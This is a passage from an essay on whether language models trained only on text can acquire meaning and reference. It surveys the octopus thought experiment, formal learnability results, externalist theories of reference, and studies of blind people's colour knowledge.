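Bender and Koller think the octopus could manage small talk, which only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. The octopus doesn't know what *rope* or *coconut* refers to, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that, and A supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. They say the octopus fails here because a useful answer requires matching words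 to real things.

They tried the question on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. One reply was that the victim should punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that no pure language model could do so. This prediction had failed by the time the paper appeared, because OpenAI had shown that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers after seeing a few examples.

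Current chatbots can also give suitable advice in the bear example. Their advice is not to run and to respond according to the type of bear, since the usual guidance is to fight back against a black bear but to play dead if a grizzly is defending itself.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, points out that the story implicitly treats the octopus as a large language model. But the octopus has only two people's messages, which may never have mentioned bears, while a model's training text includes a great deal about bears, sticks and weapons. A person who knew only those messages might do no better than the octopus. Bender and Koller can't use this difference to explain the models' success, however, because they say that the amount of form is irrelevant. They thought the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies, since people always have new things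 to say, but a model that can generalise doesn't need to memorise every reply.

*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) had already suggested that a language model might give a reasonable answer about the bear, while granting that the model couldn't recognise a bear. This appears in a section called "There is Nothing Outside the Text", after the usual translation of Derrida's sentence.

A harder version of A's request is to improvise with whatever is at hand, such as opening a sealed box with the sharp tip of a key. In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) gave ten models about 14,000 such tasks. On average, the models chose the intended object 51% of the time, but both the object and the right part of it only 19% of the time. These scores probably understate how useful the answers were, because GPT-5.2 had generated the tasks with one accepted answer each, and other workable ideas counted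 as wrong. When GPT-5.2 took the test and picked the intended object and part, another model rated the feasibility of its plans at 4.4 out of 5.

None of the ten models is current. Qwen3-32B, which takes only text, was the best at choosing. It found the object 62% of the time and both the object and the part 26% of the time, ahead of OpenAI and Google models trained on images as well as text. So a lack of images is probably not the main difficulty.

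Whether A becomes suspicious is a poor measure of understanding. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) argues that the octopus test shares the drawbacks of Alan Turing's test, in which a machine succeeds if a judge can't tell it from a person. A machine might pass without understanding, and a person who understands English perfectly but knows nothing about bears might fail.

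### From "not in the data" to "not learnable"

The argument could still be right even though the octopus is a bad illustration. But data that lack the relation between words and intents may still contain enough evidence for a learner to infer it. A single X-ray image is flat, yet a CT scanner can reconstruct the shape of an organ from many such images taken at different angles. Bender and Koller themselves call the messages between the islands a "projection" of what A and B meant. The argument therefore depends on how much of the original a learner can recover from its projections.

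The scanner works because its designers knew how X-rays pass through a body. Similarly, a learner needs some assumption about how people get from what they mean to what they write, for example that they usually write what they believe. The same need comes up when Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub and then asking it to run a program. Colleagues objected that the code includes unit tests, which check that a piece of code gives the right output for a given input. Bender and Koller replied that a learner could use these tests only if its developers had equipped it to interpret them, and that it would then have partial grounding.

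This reply weakens their conclusion a good deal, because no learner can learn anything from data without assumptions. A child who sees a dog and hears "dog" has to assume that the word refers to the animal rather than its tail. If assumptions count as grounding, the claim is only that a learner without assumptions can't learn anything from form, and such a learner couldn't learn anything from looking at dogs either.

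Bender and Koller also cite evidence that children need more than form. Dutch children who chose to watch German television, for example, didn't learn German from it. But this evidence is about children, and there may be other ways to learn a language.

### What assertions can teach

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalize the point about unit tests. In their setting, an assertion states that two expressions have the same value in a given context, like the line `assert x == 3` in a program. Programmers mostly write assertions that are true, so code contains evidence about values. To work out the most a learner could get from such evidence, they imagine one that can find out whether any two expressions have the same value in any context.

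The learner has to emulate the meaning by giving each expression a label, but it doesn't have to discover the values. A second program, which can't make any queries, must then be able to determine from the labels whether two expressions have the same value in a context.

This is always possible if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. In simple arithmetic, 2+6 is 8 in every sum. The learner asks of each possible string, in a fixed order, whether it equals 2+6, and uses the position of the first match as the label. If the order starts 9, 8, 7, the first match is in second place, so the label is 2. The learner gives 5+3 the same label and 2+2 a different one. It groups every sum correctly by value, even though its label for eight is 2 and it may have no concept of number.

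Most programming languages aren't strongly transparent, because *x* can be 2 in one program and 3 in another. English isn't either, since *she* picks out different people in different sentences. Without strong transparency, emulation can be impossible. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of languages that differ only in a secret number M, which is whole or infinite. Programs in these languages print whether a given whole number is less than M. Suppose the learner has checked 10, 500 and 1,000,000, and all of them were less than M. M could still be infinite, in which case 1,000,001 is less than M, or it could be 1,000,001, in which case it isn't. However many numbers the learner checks before it settles on its labels, the labels will be wrong for some possible M.

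The proof requires that the numbers have no upper limit and that the learner make no mistakes. If no number in the programs is above a million, the learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions. Even if a value changes between contexts, a learner that knew M in advance could emulate the language.

Someone who could run the programs and watch the screen, but couldn't look up the secret number M, would also fail to learn the meaning. They would only ever see a finite number of results, which would leave the same two possibilities open. So this theorem is about the limits of finite evidence, including text.

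Merrill and colleagues expect English to be harder than code, but they don't claim to have proved anything about it. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested the effect of transparency on real networks. Models of the same type as GPT-2, trained only on expressions from a strongly transparent logical language, could consistently evaluate and compare those expressions. When the researchers removed transparency and kept everything else the same, the models did substantially worse.

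### Recovering entailment from probabilities

A year later, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved a more hopeful result in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. A perfect model of text contains enough information to recover which sentences entail which others, if the writers of the text follow certain principles. One sentence entails another if it can't be true without the other being true. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat", but not the reverse.

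In the simplest case, writers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose a writer is equally likely to believe that John has no cats, one, two or three. The only options are to write "at least one", write "at least two", or stop. A writer who thinks John has one cat can truthfully use two of these options, so each has a probability of 1/2. One who thinks he has two or three cats can use all three. Averaging over the four beliefs gives these probabilities for the first two sentences of a text:

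| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| At least two | At least one | 1/18 |
| At least two | At least two | 1/18 |
| At least one | At least two | 1/18 |
| At least one | At least one | 17/144 |

After "at least two", the writer is exactly as likely to write "at least one" as to repeat "at least two". This equality holds only when the first sentence entails the second. After "at least one", the writer is about twice as likely to repeat it as to write "at least two", so "at least one" does not entail "at least two". A model that had learned these probabilities would contain information about which sentence entails which, without any contact with John or his cats.

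Real people don't choose true sentences at random. Merrill and colleagues therefore also considered writers who try to be informative and brief, as Grice thought speakers do. For these writers, x entails y exactly when

p(x, y) / p(x, stop) = p(y, y) / p(y, stop)

The left side compares how often writers go on from x to y with how often they stop after x. The right side measures writing y twice. If x already implies y, adding y after x tells the reader nothing new, just like repeating y.

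The proof requires a model whose probabilities match the writers' exactly. Estimating those probabilities by counting would take about 10¹⁰ sentences to test entailment between four-word sentences, roughly the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Ten-word sentences would take about ten million times as many. A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence that wasn't in its training data, but the test depends on p(y, y), the probability that a sentence y is followed by itself. People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row, so training does little to make that estimate accurate. The proof also assumes idealised writers who never repeat a point to make sure that the reader has understood it.

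In an artificial language with seven possible utterances, a simple model that looked at three utterances at a time separated entailed pairs from the rest, and did so better than counting.

Merrill and colleagues also proved a broader result that doesn't assume such writers. Text determines any relation of meaning, provided that for any two rival accounts of what the sentences mean, some text would be more probable under one than the other. The proof gives no method for extracting the relation. And recovering entailment amounts to recovering meaning only if the ability to judge entailment captures all of semantics, as *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) makes clear.

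### Left and right on a shelf

Entailment can leave open what the words refer to. Suppose a shelf holds, from left to right, a jug, a postcard and a candle. People write about it using only the names of the objects and the words *left*, *right* and *between*.

All their texts can also be read with *left* and *right* swapped, and with *jug* meaning the candle and *candle* meaning the jug. "The jug is left of the postcard" then means that the candle is right of the postcard, which is also true. Every other sentence keeps its truth value too, because swapping the objects at the two ends of the shelf cancels out swapping the directions. The two readings also agree about which sentences entail which. A learner with every text that people could write about this shelf therefore couldn't tell which object *jug* names.

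Suppose the texts also mention weight, and the jug is the heaviest of the three objects and the postcard the lightest. On the perverse reading, "The jug is heavier than the candle" compares the candle with the jug, so it is true only if *heavier* means lighter. "The candle is heavier than the postcard" compares the jug with the postcard, so it is true only if *heavier* means heavier. The word can't mean both, so the perverse reading fails. Ordinary text contains millions of such facts, and a rival reading has to fit all of them.

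Some rival readings could survive if we gave other words contrived meanings. If the candle is the tallest object and the postcard the shortest, we can keep the perverse reading by taking *heavier* to mean taller. More facts make this harder. But the American philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that we can swap any objects in this way and keep every sentence true, if the other words' meanings can be as strange as we like. His argument applies to people's words as much as to a model's, so it doesn't show that models are worse off.

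A text-only learner could also fail to detect an exchange of meanings that affects everything at once, such as swapping *left* and *right*. It can't see what the texts describe, so it has to work out the world along with the words. Every text would then fit both our world and its exact mirror image, with the meanings of the two words exchanged. Knowing that most people are right-handed wouldn't help the learner tell the two worlds apart, because most people in the mirror world use the other hand and call it the right one.

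Martin Gardner, an American writer on mathematics, called a similar puzzle the Ozma problem. How could we tell distant aliens which side we call left if we could send them only radio messages, with no pictures? Physicists supplied an answer in 1957, when they reported that decaying cobalt nuclei give off electrons in a pattern that a mirror would reverse. The aliens could repeat the experiment and look at the result, but a learner with only text could not.

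That learner would still lack very little. It could work out that a driver who turns left twice is heading back the way she came, and it could even give correct directions, since the person following them knows which way is left. It could learn which way is left from a single look at a crowd of people writing, because most people write with their right hand.

In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) compare language to a shared codebook. They say that text contains the index to the entries and the relations among them, while the senses provide the content. This division seems too sharp, because in the shelf example the relations alone rule out a wrong reading of *jug* once the texts mention weight.

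### Using text that people have already grounded

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, accept that language models often give true and useful answers, but argue that they do so by avoiding the symbol grounding problem rather than solving it. Like Harnad, they point out that the people who wrote the training text had already grounded their words. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé think this grounding came through perception, action and social life.

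They present this in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects and the arrows between them. One arrow, standing for experience, leads directly from a person's situation to the world. Another route leads through texts that the person consults and interprets. The model's route has no arrow for experience. It runs from a prompt through the trained model to an output, which a person then interprets. On this account, a model that produces "Paris is the capital of France" has learned only that people write that sentence, and the reader applies it to Paris.

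The diagram makes the claim precise but doesn't prove it, because Floridi and colleagues chose to leave the arrow out. Their reason is that a model inherits the structure of people's language, but "inheritance is not possession". Even if something inside the model tracks a feature of the world, they argue, it does so only through what people have written.

The best reply starts from what they say about people. They list reading other people's documents as one way to learn that Paris is the capital of France, and they count testimony as a connection to the city. Nobody alive has met Julius Caesar, and we know about him mostly from texts. If we can think about Caesar through a long chain of other people's words, then a connection can survive being passed on in words.

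Floridi and colleagues could answer that someone who reads about Caesar already knows men and knives at first hand. The difference is real, and Harnad made the same point with his dictionary. But this answer changes their objection, because it accepts second-hand information as long as the learner has something first-hand to start from, and a camera might supply that. They reject cameras and robots as well, arguing that these process digital representations and don't experience anything. That objection is about experience, and it would apply equally to a robot that had never processed any text.

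They also think missing grounding makes hallucinations unavoidable, but they define a hallucination broadly, as any statement that a well-informed person couldn't have drawn from the relevant reliable sources. By this definition, a customer-service chatbot for the payments company Klarna hallucinates when it correctly answers a question about Python, just as it does when it invents a refund policy. Missing grounding also can't fully explain false statements, since people with working senses make confident mistakes about places they have only read about.

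### Which versions of the argument survive

Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. In the same paper, they discuss programs that had learned to translate between two languages from separate collections of text in each, with no translated examples. They say that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. By the same reasoning, a model's good advice about bears shows only that such advice doesn't require understanding.

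The prediction was wrong about arithmetic, and the bear example no longer supports it. No result could refute the reasoning about translation, because under that reasoning each success becomes one more task that doesn't need meaning. It can still serve as a proposal about how to use the word *meaning*, but it can't predict what models will be unable to do.

As a claim about learning, the argument holds for learners that assume nothing about the people who write, and for languages like the ones with a secret number. It also holds wherever meanings could be swapped and still fit every sentence. How many such swaps English allows depends on English and the world. Bender and Koller proposed a good way to investigate this. They imagined training a model on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then asking it how many dogs in a picture are jumping.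 They thought the task impossible, but a learner could match words to pictures without seeing a single caption if the relations among words are similar enough to the relations among pictures and neither has too many symmetries.

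## Could the words of a text-trained model refer to things?

The words of a text-trained model could refer to things, because reference doesn't require direct contact with the thing referred to. Most people can talk about Napoleon or uranium without having encountered either. It is harder to show that anything inside the model refers to Napoleon, and harder still to show that the model itself refers to him in the way a speaker who has him in mind does.

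Specialists were divided on a related question even before ChatGPT appeared. Van Duijn and colleagues report that about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that some text-only model, given enough data and computing power, could understand language in some non-trivial sense. A researcher could agree with this and still think that no existing model understood anything. Understanding may also require more than reference, so a researcher who disagreed could still think that a model's words refer.

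### Does a concept's role settle what it refers to?

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that reference matters less to meaning than critics of language models assume. The term *perpetual motion machine* means something, although no such machine could exist. Even the meaning of *postage stamp* depends little on the physical features of stamps. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, or too small to see, or larger than a house for very large parcels. Roughly, people call something a postage stamp if they pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

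So Piantadosi and Hill think the meaning of *postage stamp* lies mainly in its conceptual role, its relations to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery. Their case for language models has three steps:

1. A concept gets much of its meaning from its role among other concepts.
2. People's concepts shape what they write, so text contains evidence of these roles.
3. A model that learns to predict text may recover the roles, much as an astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements.

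If this is right, researchers can't tell from the training data alone which meanings a model has, and they have to look at how its internal states relate to each other.

Conceptual role resembles Saussure's value because a change in one place can affect the whole system. When credit cards became a form of payment, for example, people knew at once that they could use them to buy stamps. But Saussure defined value by contrast, and we learn only what a stamp is not by contrasting *stamp* with *postmark* and *sticker*. A conceptual role also includes what someone can infer, such as that a letter without a stamp may not arrive. Value also belongs to a language that a community shares, while a conceptual role belongs to an individual mind.

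Piantadosi and Hill say that someone who has the right relations between concepts can determine what a concept refers to. A traveller who already recognises letters and payments could do this. In the country with glass stamps, she could find out what a stamp was by watching what people bought and stuck on their letters. But if none of her words were connected to anything in the world, she would be no better off than the learner with Harnad's Chinese dictionary.

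Putnam's story of Twin Earth is a harder case. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers has the chemical formula XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, *water* has the same role on both. Yet it refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, so the word's role can't determine what it refers to.

Piantadosi and Hill say that people "revised their reference" for *water* when they learned its composition. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reject the idea that the word changed its meaning. Scientists discovered that *water* was H₂O, so people had been talking about the same liquid all along. This seems right, and it counts against treating a concept's role as a complete theory of reference. But Piantadosi and Hill don't need a complete theory, because they treat reference as an optional part of a concept's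 role, one that matters for *water* but not for *justice*.

Logical words such as *and* should be the easiest case, because they don't name anything. Someone who accepts "It is cold" and "It is wet" can infer "It is cold and wet", and from that can infer each part. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) grant that a model may follow these rules, but deny that this is enough to give its *and* a meaning. An electrical circuit called an AND-gate has the same structure, since its output is on only when both inputs are on, and nobody thinks the circuit means *and*. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the rules give *and* its meaning only if it joins statements that can be true or false.

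This objection relies on their other argument, that a model's sentences don't state anything. If a model's "It is cold" does state that it is cold, its *and* joins statements just as ours does.

### Words that arrive with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Luke, who is taking a logic class and has read just one sentence about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved this, so the only substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel. Yet if Luke texts a friend "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel. If ants happened to form the same sentence in the sand, they wouldn't be saying anything about anyone.

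Luke's case supports externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. The American philosopher Saul Kripke proposed a version in which a name starts with something like a baptism and then passes from speaker to speaker. Putnam added that people defer to experts. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false if she calls an elm a beech, because "beech" in her mouth refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

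Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models. People had already used the words in a model's training text to refer to things, so the text is more than strings of letters. If Luke can refer to Peano without any experience of him, a model's lack of experience doesn't prevent it from referring either. Like Luke, the model doesn't have to be able to discover the word's history. The argument is therefore compatible with Bender and Koller's claim that a model can't learn what words refer to, because a word can have a referent even if its user could never work out what it is.

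Another of their characters, Izzy, has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and lets him reply by thought. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to say that he has joined our speech community and refers to Peano. If he does, contact through text alone doesn't rule out reference. But Izzy also wants to get out, so the story doesn't show whether he could refer to anything without wishes or intentions.

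### Member of the community or copier?

Mandelkern and Linzen think the central question is whether a model belongs to the community that uses the name. They don't claim to settle it, though they note that chatbots take part in conversation in ordinary ways. Kripke held that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same person as those they heard it from. If someone hears *Napoleon* and gives the name to a pet aardvark, that use doesn't refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think this intention can be very slight, since children refer to things without any explicit idea of a speech community.

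Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have even slight intentions of this kind, partly on the grounds that a model represents *bat* by the same vector whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. That is true only of the token's embedding, because the vectors a transformer then computes for each occurrence depend on the surrounding words.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account requires little for an implicit intention. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she believes that the animal is stuck there. On their account, her intention is just the fact that this belief, which includes the concept of the animal, explains what she says. A model might have a state that plays a similar role and leads it to continue with words about wings rather than cricket. They would answer that such a state represents only tokens. The dispute then depends on what would make an internal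 state represent an animal.

Their conclusion is also hard to accept. Suppose a chatbot is asked whether any mammals can fly and answers that a bat can. They think nothing determines whether "bat" refers to the animal or the sports equipment, and that readers give the answer an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. But the answer describes the bat as a mammal, so the conventions of English seem enough to rule out the sports equipment.

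In a comparison by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* keeps its meaning even though the copier has no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that the copier preserves Carson's text, whereas a model writes new sentences. But a name can keep its referent in a new sentence without a speaker. A station's announcement system can assemble "The train to Leeds is late" from recordings of single words, and *Leeds* still refers to Leeds. Engineers, however, decided which recording the system would play for which city. Nobody did this for a language model, so training would have to link its names to their referents.

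The aardvark example also illustrates a difference between a chatbot and a photocopier. If a user says that Napoleon is the name of an aardvark in a story, a chatbot can describe him eating termites, then discuss the emperor when asked about Waterloo. A photocopier does nothing comparable. The chatbot's behaviour doesn't prove that it has the intention Kripke describes, but something in the model keeps the two uses of the name separate.

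Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that models aren't sensitive to meaning. They imagine a language with the same grammar as English, and texts with all the same statistics, but completely different meanings. They say a model trained on it would end up with the same parameters as one trained on English. But a person on Earth and another on Twin Earth could also have the same thoughts about *water* while their words referred to different liquids. If externalists are right about these two people, identical parameters don't show that a model's words lack referents.

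Other philosophers try to explain reference without intentions. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think a system can refer to the dominant source of the information it received in training. The objection is that if most training text about someone called Muhammad concerned a famous boxer, a bank's chatbot would be talking about the boxer when it told a customer called Muhammad his credit score. The theory could avoid this by also counting information in the conversation, where the customer's details appear.

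### Objections to the history itself

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history does not generally ground its reference. He draws on work about contrastive explanations, which show why one thing happened rather than another. A ticket may explain why a passenger is on the train to Leeds rather than the one to York, but not why she is travelling at all. Similarly, a word's history might explain why *Peano* refers to Peano rather than Gödel, but not why it refers to anybody. If so, Mandelkern and Linzen can't infer a word's reference from its history without a further premise about its user.

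Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply to Mandelkern and Linzen as internalists, who look for meaning inside the speaker's head. They describe externalism as the view that an unbroken chain of uses connects every occurrence of a name to its bearer. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the linguist Noam Chomsky, the best-known internalist, thinks the meanings of public words are projections of the meanings in each speaker's private language, which an innate faculty shapes. On that view, a history of public use couldn't give a model's words their meaning, and the model would need something like a private language of its own.

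Internalists then have to explain how Luke refers to Peano, since what he believes about Peano fits Gödel better. If they say that he is thinking of "the man people call Peano", the referent depends on how other people use the name, which brings back the history that internalists wanted to do without.

### What does training select for?

In the 2026 journal version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière look for reference in a model's internal states. They ask whether these states carry information about the world and whether a history of selection gave them the function of carrying it. A heart, for example, both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump because pumping helped earlier animals survive.

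The information is fairly easy to find, since rain affects what people write, and what they write affects the model. The function is harder to establish, because the model is directly trained only to predict the next token.

Later training most clearly gives a model's internal states the function of carrying information about the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when judges reward the more accurate answers, training selects internal states because they carry this information.

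Judges reward what they *believe* is accurate, so if they all think the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, training will reinforce the mistake. The states might then have the function of tracking the judges' opinions instead of the facts. A similar doubt applies to a child whose parents tell her that whales are fish, but her word *whale* still refers to whales, because her parents' opinions, though partly wrong, depend on whales. The problem is smaller when the reward depends on whether a program succeeds instead of on a judge's opinion.

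Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if training on human preferences, a marginal procedure, made the difference between meaning and no meaning, since models are already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive is separate from being about something. A complex system can produce impressive output without having any states that represent its surroundings, while a simple animal can have such states.

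This answer is fair, but it has an awkward consequence. They imagine two models with exactly the same parameters. The first was trained on human preferences, while the second only learned to predict text and matches the first by an extraordinary coincidence. On their theory, the second model lacks whatever reference the first gained from the preferences, although the two would behave identically. Some things do depend on their history in this way. A perfect forgery of a banknote, for example, isn't money. But anyone who thinks reference should affect what a system can do will find the consequence hard to accept.

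### Can prediction alone be enough?

In a blog post about the journal version, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue "more tentatively" that training on text prediction alone may sometimes be enough for a model's words to refer to things. There are many more descriptions than situations to describe, so a model can predict text more efficiently if it represents the situations themselves.

Suppose people start their letters by saying that the day is rainy or dry, and there are 1,000 ways to say each. They then add one of 50 remarks, such as "I got soaked". A model that stored a probability for each pair of opening and remark would need 2,000 × 50 = 100,000 numbers. If the remark depends only on the weather, a model could instead use one internal state that records whether the day is rainy or dry. It would need 2,000 entries to link the openings to that state and 2 × 50 = 100 probabilities for the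 remarks, a total of 2,100.

This explains why training might produce such a state, but the state could be about the rain itself or only about what the writer says about the rain. In an honest letter the two usually agree. When they differ, as in a novel or a lie, the next sentence depends on what the writer says. Training on prediction therefore rewards the model for tracking the writer's account, even if there was no rain.

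Coelho Mollo and Millière's best evidence comes from a network trained on move lists from the board game Othello. It developed internal states that represent the board, and when researchers changed those states, the network's predicted moves changed to match. But a complete list of moves determines where every piece is, so the text can't misdescribe the board. The example therefore shows that prediction can produce states that track something other than words, but not what training selects for when a text misdescribes the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the argument to restricted domains for the similar reason that most writing doesn't follow fixed rules.

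They also suggest that a model's states may have contents unlike human concepts. A mild example would be a state that means "rainy, according to the writer" rather than just "rainy". The theories would then give different answers about the word *rain* in the model's output. The word could inherit its usual referent from English speakers, even though the state that produced it wasn't quite about rain.

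Harnad criticised the first version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument in a 2023 blog post, *Vector Grounding?*. He again objects that grounding can't be "indirect all the way down". Coelho Mollo and Millière can agree, because their chain ends with people who saw the rain. They and Harnad disagree about whose contact with the world counts. Harnad says that when blind people learn about colours from sighted people, they ground what they learn in their *own* experience. Luke's case can't settle this dispute, because although he never met Peano, he has met many other people. Izzy's case comes closer to a test, though it is only imaginary.

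In a comment on the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how a model differs from the simple controllers in machines, which engineers also adjust until they behave well. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that a controller's state represents a temperature, because they don't claim that such a system has a mind or understands anything. Their theory requires little for reference, and by itself it gives no reason to think that a model also has a mind or understanding.

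### Rules, signals and profiles

Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that the symbol grounding problem doesn't apply to language models. As *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) summarises his argument, utterances get their meaning from norms for using words, and these norms leave traces in text that a model can learn. The argument develops Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word lies in its use. According to Floridi and colleagues, Gubelmann thinks that human feedback and similar training involve models in some of the practices these norms govern.

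Floridi and colleagues reply that people use models in their practices, but the models don't take part in them. Taking part would require a model to have experiences and be accountable for what it says. If an airline's chatbot promises a refund, for example, passengers will hold the airline, not the chatbot, to the promise.

Accountability matters less for referring than for promising. A two-year-old can talk about the family dog even though nobody would hold her to a promise. A better objection is that some rules for using words involve more than words. Following the rules for *red* includes passing Harnad's test by picking out the red cup when asked, which a text-only model can't do. The grounding problem then becomes a question about which rules a model can follow.

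Yetman (2025), in *Text as a source of perceptual signal*, questions whether text-only models are cut off from the world. Yetman argues that human writing, like the light that reaches eyes and the pressure waves that reach ears, carries enough information about the world to be a source of perceptual signals, and that recent language models are suitably receptive to it. This doesn't imply that the models perceive anything, but Yetman concludes that they can have grounded symbols without any other kind of input.

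Text is comparable to a sense such as sight in the amount of information it provides, but not in how that information arrives. Unlike light, a sentence reaches the model only through a writer's choices, so text is more like testimony than perception.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, objects to picturing reference as a single hook between a word and a thing. We judge whether someone means Paris in France or Paris in Texas by how she uses the name, what she distinguishes it from, and how she responds to correction, since we can't inspect her mind. Rhee calls this pattern a referential profile. People build their profiles partly from perception and memory, while a model can have only a derivative version, which training extracts from human language and stores across many numbers.

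Profiles describe well how we find out what someone is talking about, but they can't always determine the referent. Luke's profile of Peano would lead us to Gödel, even though Luke is referring to Peano. Rhee accepts that a chain of use can connect a word to its referent, and adds profiles to explain how a model selects the right information in context. The two ideas are compatible if the chain of use fixes the referent and the profile guides how the word is used.

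### Before and after training on feedback

The theories give these answers for a model trained only to predict text and for one that has had further training on feedback:

| Theory | Trained only to predict text | Trained further on feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual role | Can have much of a word's meaning, but roles alone may leave the referent open | The same, perhaps with more accurate roles |
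| Inherited reference | Yes, if it belongs to the speech community | The same condition, though conversation makes membership more plausible |
| Function and history | Perhaps, in restricted domains | Yes, where the feedback depends on the facts |
| Norms of use | Can learn the traces that norms leave in text | Yes, if feedback makes it a participant |
| Text as a perceptual signal | Yes, if it is suitably receptive | The same |
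| Referential profiles | Possibly, in a derivative form | The same |
| Speaker's intention | No, according to Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No |

Feedback matters most to the theory of function and history, and on that theory, whether a model's words refer can vary from word to word. Suppose judges with medical training rate thousands of answers about aspirin, but nobody rates an answer about a village that the training text mentions twice. Feedback could then help make the model's states for *aspirin* about the drug, but it would do much less for the village's name. Luke's way of referring to Peano would work equally well for both words.

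## What do experiments show that text teaches about the world?

Text can teach a learner how colours resemble each other, roughly where cities are, and what people find exciting or sad. It seems to teach less about smelling, touching and handling things, although newer studies suggest that the gap depends partly on how researchers ask their questions. These experiments compare what a learner without a certain kind of experience knows with what people who have had it know, and they don't test whether a model's words refer to anything.

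### What people born blind know about colour

Research has found that blind adults know, for example, that red is more like orange than like blue. This doesn't support the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke, who argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He thought someone blind from birth might learn to say that marigolds are yellow but believe that *yellow* described how they felt to the touch.

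Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults cards with the names of 30 animals in Braille or print. The participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers counted how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' results. A correlation of 1 would mean that both groups ranked the pairs identically, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. They also scored how consistently sighted people described their piles, and the score was higher when people used fewer words and agreed on them more.

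| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Consistency of sighted people's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted people agreed least about animals' colour, the feature that sighted people describe most consistently. Sighted participants put the flamingo in a pile with the pig because both are pink, but blind participants formed no such piles. If blind people learned about animals' appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have agreed with sighted people most about colour. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings. The same reasoning doesn't work for colour, because swans and crows are both birds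 but swans are white and crows are black.

When blind and sighted participants put 13 animals in order of size, the average order was nearly the same in both groups, but individuals differed greatly. Individual sighted participants agreed with a reference order about 81% of the time, and individual blind participants only about 50%.

*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a second study by Kim and other colleagues, published in 2021, with 20 blind and 19 sighted adults. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas were yellow, while nearly all the sighted ones did. Yet both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, but thought this less likely for two books. They also made similar judgements about invented objects, such as a green gem that people on a remote island used for power. So the blind participants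 understood why things have the colours they do, even when they didn't know a particular object's colour.

Some of the blind participants' mistakes were quite reasonable. Trott reports in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* that some of them said polar bears are black to absorb heat. Polar bears do have black skin under their white fur.

Blind people are still a poor comparison for a text-only model, because they can touch, hear and smell things and move among them. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* asked blind and sighted people to mime words. The blind participants gestured less often than the sighted ones for animals and for objects that people can't handle, but just as often for objects that people can handle. Colour is a better test, since it can't be heard or felt. The studies therefore show that language can teach someone how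 colours work without any experience of colour, but not that it could do so for someone with no experience of anything.

### Why Helen Keller is weak evidence

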